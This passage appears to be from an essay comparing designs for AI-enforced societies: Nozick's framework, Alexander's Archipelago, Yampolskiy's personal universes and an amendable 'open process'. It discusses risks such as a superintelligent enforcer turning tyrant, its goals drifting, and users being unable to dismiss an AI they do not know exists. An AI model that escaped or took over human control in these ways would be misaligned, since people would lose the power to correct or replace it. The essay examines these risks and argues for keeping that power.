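UniGov's duty to prevent indirect harm could also expand until UniGov governed everything, a problem Alexander raises at the start of the essay. Almost everyone agrees that a government may stop people from breaking legs and picking pockets, but people can also claim that tobacco advertisements, religious schools or gay marriage harm society indirectly. If UniGov accepted such claims, each island could ask it to suppress another's customs, and people would again struggle to control one another's lives, this time through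 UniGov. But UniGov couldn't reject all such claims and still limit carbon emissions, because their harm is also indirect.

Alexander imagines that people would be proud of the Archipelago because it lets them be different. That would be the kind of overlapping consensus Rawls hoped for, but Alexander just assumes it. Without it, the residents of every island would be paying for an army, UniGov, that they felt no loyalty to. UniGov's power also makes it the most likely source of tyranny. In the essay, it burns the city of any community that tries to stop people from leaving, which would punish other residents who also wanted to go. A superintelligent UniGov could instead bring out whoever had asked for help.

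### A universe for each person

In *Personal Universes* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposes the most extreme form of separation, in which a superintelligence would give each person a simulated universe and keep adjusting it to what that person wanted. He thinks it is probably impossible to combine everyone's values without sacrificing some people's interests. People might live in their universes as software, or in their present bodies while robots looked after them. A user could be a king or a slave, and could undo any action she regretted.

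The proposal would remove many causes of conflict. Ten billion people with a simulated universe each could all be first, which is impossible in a shared world. Their rivals would be philosophical zombies, characters who behave like people but have no experiences. Some users might find beating them worthless. Yampolskiy suggests making people forget that they are in a simulation, mainly to protect them from the distress of feeling that nothing outside their minds is real.

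Forgetting would also take away their means of escape, because they couldn't ask to go to an outside they didn't know existed or vote to dismiss an AI they had never heard of.

Yampolskiy claims that his design is better for everyone except people who want others to get less of what they want, but this overlooks people who want their lives to be real. Elsewhere in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give people any experiences they liked, and he thought most of us would refuse to plug in. Fear of change may explain some of this reluctance. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, about half chose to stay. Because the other half did not, a utopia that used force only against troublemakers would have to leave many people outside the machines.

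In this design, the separation between universes is fixed, but almost everything inside them may change. A superintelligence enforces the separation by acting as the "operating system" of physical reality, protecting the computers and dividing up their power. Yampolskiy says that if the AI running one universe fails, only that universe suffers. A failure of the operating system, however, would affect everyone at once. Yampolskiy also expects that people with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other universes or the computers that run them, and he leaves the security of those computers for future work.

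Computing power could run out too. Yampolskiy cites Bostrom's estimate that the energy in our supercluster of galaxies could support trillions of simulated universes. But Tomasik points out that even selfish people can want unlimited resources, since they can make endless copies of themselves. If the number of users doubled each year, ten billion would become ten trillion in a decade. The AI would have to limit copying, and Tomasik notes that some people wouldn't call a society with such limits a utopia.

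### Wanting other people

Separation does least for people whose wishes depend on someone else. If Ben wants to live with Anna but she wants nothing to do with him, she can move away in both Nozick's framework and the Archipelago. Yampolskiy allows people to share a universe but recommends a "divorce" option. All three designs favour the person who wants to be apart, which is reasonable because the alternative is forcing Anna to stay.

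An AI could offer Ben a simulated Anna instead. If she has no experiences, he may feel he is living with a doll. If she does, she is another person and might not want him either. The AI could design her to love him, but then it would be creating a person to suit someone else's wishes, much as Huxley's World State does.

Even when nobody is so one-sided, people may never settle on an arrangement. In 1962, the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley showed this with four people who have to share two rooms. A's first choice of roommate is B, B's is C, and C's is A. All three put D last.

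| Sharing | Left with D | Who would rather change |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | C | B prefers C to A, and C prefers B to D |
| B and C | A | C prefers A to B, and A prefers C to D |
| C and A | B | A prefers B to C, and B prefers A to D |

In some groups, however people share rooms, there are always two who would rather share with each other than with their present room-mates. No arrangement is stable for such a group, so a superintelligence could only change what people want or restrict how often they move.

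People who want to govern others have a similar problem. A would-be king can look for volunteers in the Archipelago or have millions of obedient characters in a personal universe. But if he wants power over people who would rather be free, no design that lets them leave can satisfy him, and he has a strong motive to seize control of whatever protects them.

### Children

Children born into a community haven't chosen it as its founders did. Nozick saw that someone would have to make sure these children knew about other ways to live, even though their parents might think it essential to keep them from hearing about freer communities nearby.

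Alexander gives this task to UniGov. It enforces strict laws on how people bring up children, and every child has to take a class with a UniGov teacher to learn about the other communities and where to ask for a ticket. The list of places they can go always begins with a neutral capital that admits anyone and ends with a reminder that they may found their own community. Alexander doesn't think this solution is perfect, because a child may believe that leaving would be wicked or would betray her family.

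The class also conflicts with UniGov's promise to let each community decide what information to admit. The United States Supreme Court settled a real dispute of this kind in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), ruling that Amish parents could take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14, because further schooling threatened their religious way of life. Justice William Douglas objected that the court should also have asked the children. Most Amish children join the church as adults, perhaps because they are content, or because they see little chance of a good life elsewhere with eight years of schooling.

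Communities have a strong motive to limit what children learn. Suppose that a community of 10,000 keeps 90% of each generation, couples have two children on average, and nobody joins from outside. After a thousand years, or about 33 generations, it will have roughly 310 members. It can avoid this by having more children, attracting converts, or making the outside world sound worse than it is. UniGov would have to guard against such misrepresentation in every community and every generation.

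Yampolskiy doesn't discuss children. A universe meant to satisfy a child's wishes would first shape those wishes, whether she grew up in her parents' universe, which the AI has fitted to their wishes, or in one of her own, where the AI would in effect bring her up.

### Fixing only the process

A society can also fix only how people may change it and leave its future open. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could be stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. AI would prevent coups and rigged elections but would carry out the result of an honest vote, even if it transformed society.

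Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a design that protects the conditions for careful thought and leaves the conclusions to later generations might appeal to people who are very unsure what the distant future should look like. If people became more confident over the centuries, they could gradually make more of their values permanent. They might never make a single decision to settle the question for good, which makes the approach easier to start but also makes it easy to settle the question too early without noticing.

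MacAskill, who opposes aiming for a particular utopia, calls a good starting point of this kind a "viatopia", from the Latin word for "way". A society in this state could find its way to a future close to the best possible, whatever that turned out to be. He suggests that it would have a very low risk of catastrophe, keep many options open, let different moral views flourish, and make its most important decisions only after careful reflection. A viatopia may be pleasant to live in, but it is valuable mainly for what it leads to, so one that lasted for ever without leading to a better future would have failed.

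People would still have to agree on what to protect in the meantime. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, suggest a way to look for such agreement without first settling which values are right. They ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change each person's present views. For example, they ask whether someone will have reason to care more or less about economic equality than she does today when AI does nearly all the work. If people with very different values should all shift their views in the same direction, they can support a policy together.

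A shared direction isn't enough. Suppose the new situation gives A and B more reason to harm each other. Their views have moved the same way, but Bostrom and his co-authors reject the advice to "put greater emphasis on attacking each other" because nobody would want everyone to follow it.

They also point out that people alive today have a personal interest in how soon the benefits arrive. Superintelligence might lead to medicine that stops ageing, so some of them could die because of a long delay. Dying people may be less willing than healthy people to spend a century reflecting. People would probably tolerate a long period of reflection only if they got medicine, safety and comfort straight away and postponed just the decisions that would be hard to reverse.

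A process can fail even if the AI protects it perfectly. A majority may vote to ruin a minority, someone may manipulate the voters, or people who hate the result may stop supporting the process.

### Who may amend the process?

If voters can change any rule, they can vote to end voting. In March 1933, the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without parliament's consent. The vote passed with the two-thirds majority the constitution required, after the Nazis had arrested or driven away the Communist members. West Germany's 1949 constitution therefore forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity.

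A ban on changing a rule works only while people are willing to enforce it. Franco's regime declared its founding principles permanent and unalterable in 1958, but its own parliament voted by a large majority in 1976 for a law that led to free elections. An AI might be able to make a rule truly unalterable, and people could not then quietly ignore the rule if it turned out to be a mistake. This is a reason to give an AI a much shorter list of permanent rules than a human constitution could safely contain.

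A less drastic protection is to make amendments slow. Suppose someone proposes a disastrous amendment every ten years, and each proposal has a 5% chance of winning a vote. If one vote is enough, the chance that none passes in a thousand years is about 0.6%. If each proposal has to win three votes, years apart, and the results are independent, the chance rises to about 99%. A good reform with a 60% chance of winning each vote would also take longer, usually four or five proposals, or about half a century, but it would eventually pass.

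The results of successive votes may not be independent, because a popular movement can last for decades. If a disastrous proposal that has won once has an 80% chance of winning each later vote, the chance of avoiding disaster for a thousand years falls to about 4%. The delay between votes must therefore be long enough for people to calm down or for a new generation to grow up.

The rules also have to define who can vote. In a world of ten billion people, a man who made twenty billion copies of himself would win every election if each copy had a vote. If only human beings could vote, a population of conscious AIs might have no say in how others treated them. Whoever decides who can vote can control the process without amending it, so that rule should be at least as hard to change as any other rule.

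An AI that enforces the process would also have to interpret it. For example, it would have to decide whether a vote was free if half the voters had changed their minds after talking to a very persuasive machine. A series of such judgements could change the constitution as much as an amendment would. People could reduce this danger by letting other AIs publish objections to each judgement, giving a human court the final decision, and keeping the power to replace the enforcer without giving up the process.

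One rule seems a good candidate for permanence: no generation may take away the next generation's power to amend the rules. This would stop a majority from voting for a permanent dictatorship. It would also stop people from settling anything else for good, however long they had thought about it, which some of them would consider a serious loss.

### Comparing the designs

The designs could work better together than apart, because they have different weaknesses. The right to leave protects minorities from a hostile majority, and voting lets people correct or replace a central power that abuses its position. Separate communities would also give voters evidence about which ways of living work. Nozick argued that even people who believe in one best society should want many experiments, since nobody could design the best one from scratch. Bader agrees that it is safer to try many communities and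 drop the failures. Personal universes could be one option for people who knew what they were choosing and could come back.

The most durable design is therefore probably an archipelago whose members can slowly amend almost all of its rules and can dismiss the AI that enforces them. It would be easier to change than a design that nobody could amend, but more likely to remain worth keeping. It would still depend on an enforcer strong enough to protect people who want to leave and willing to step down when members vote to replace it. In the table, "open process" means a single society whose only fixed rules are about how it may change.

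| Threat | Nozick's framework | Archipelago | Personal universes | Open process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining failure | The state prevents violence, but members may keep leaving for better terms | UniGov also deals with pollution and people who exploit a community | Users have little to bargain over except computing power | Votes settle disputes while losers expect to win another time |
| Bias | False beliefs may keep people in bad communities | Children learn about alternatives, but adults may not | The AI may indulge a user's false beliefs | Reflection may correct mistakes, but persuaders may exploit them |
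| Status | Communities offer many rankings, but people can compare communities | The same, and people may compete to control UniGov | Everyone can be first, but only among characters | People compete for office and influence |
| Plural values | Suits people who care mainly about their own community | Suits the same people, unless they want to keep children ignorant | Suits people who don't mind what happens in other universes | Everyone can keep arguing, but a majority may overrule a minority |
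| Drift | Communities change freely, and the state may slowly take on more powers | UniGov may gradually widen its idea of harm | A change in the operating system's goals would affect everyone | The AI must tell legitimate change from drift |
| Domination | A strong community may overpower a weak state | UniGov may become a tyrant | Users depend on the AI for everything they experience | Voters can dismiss the enforcer only if it obeys them |
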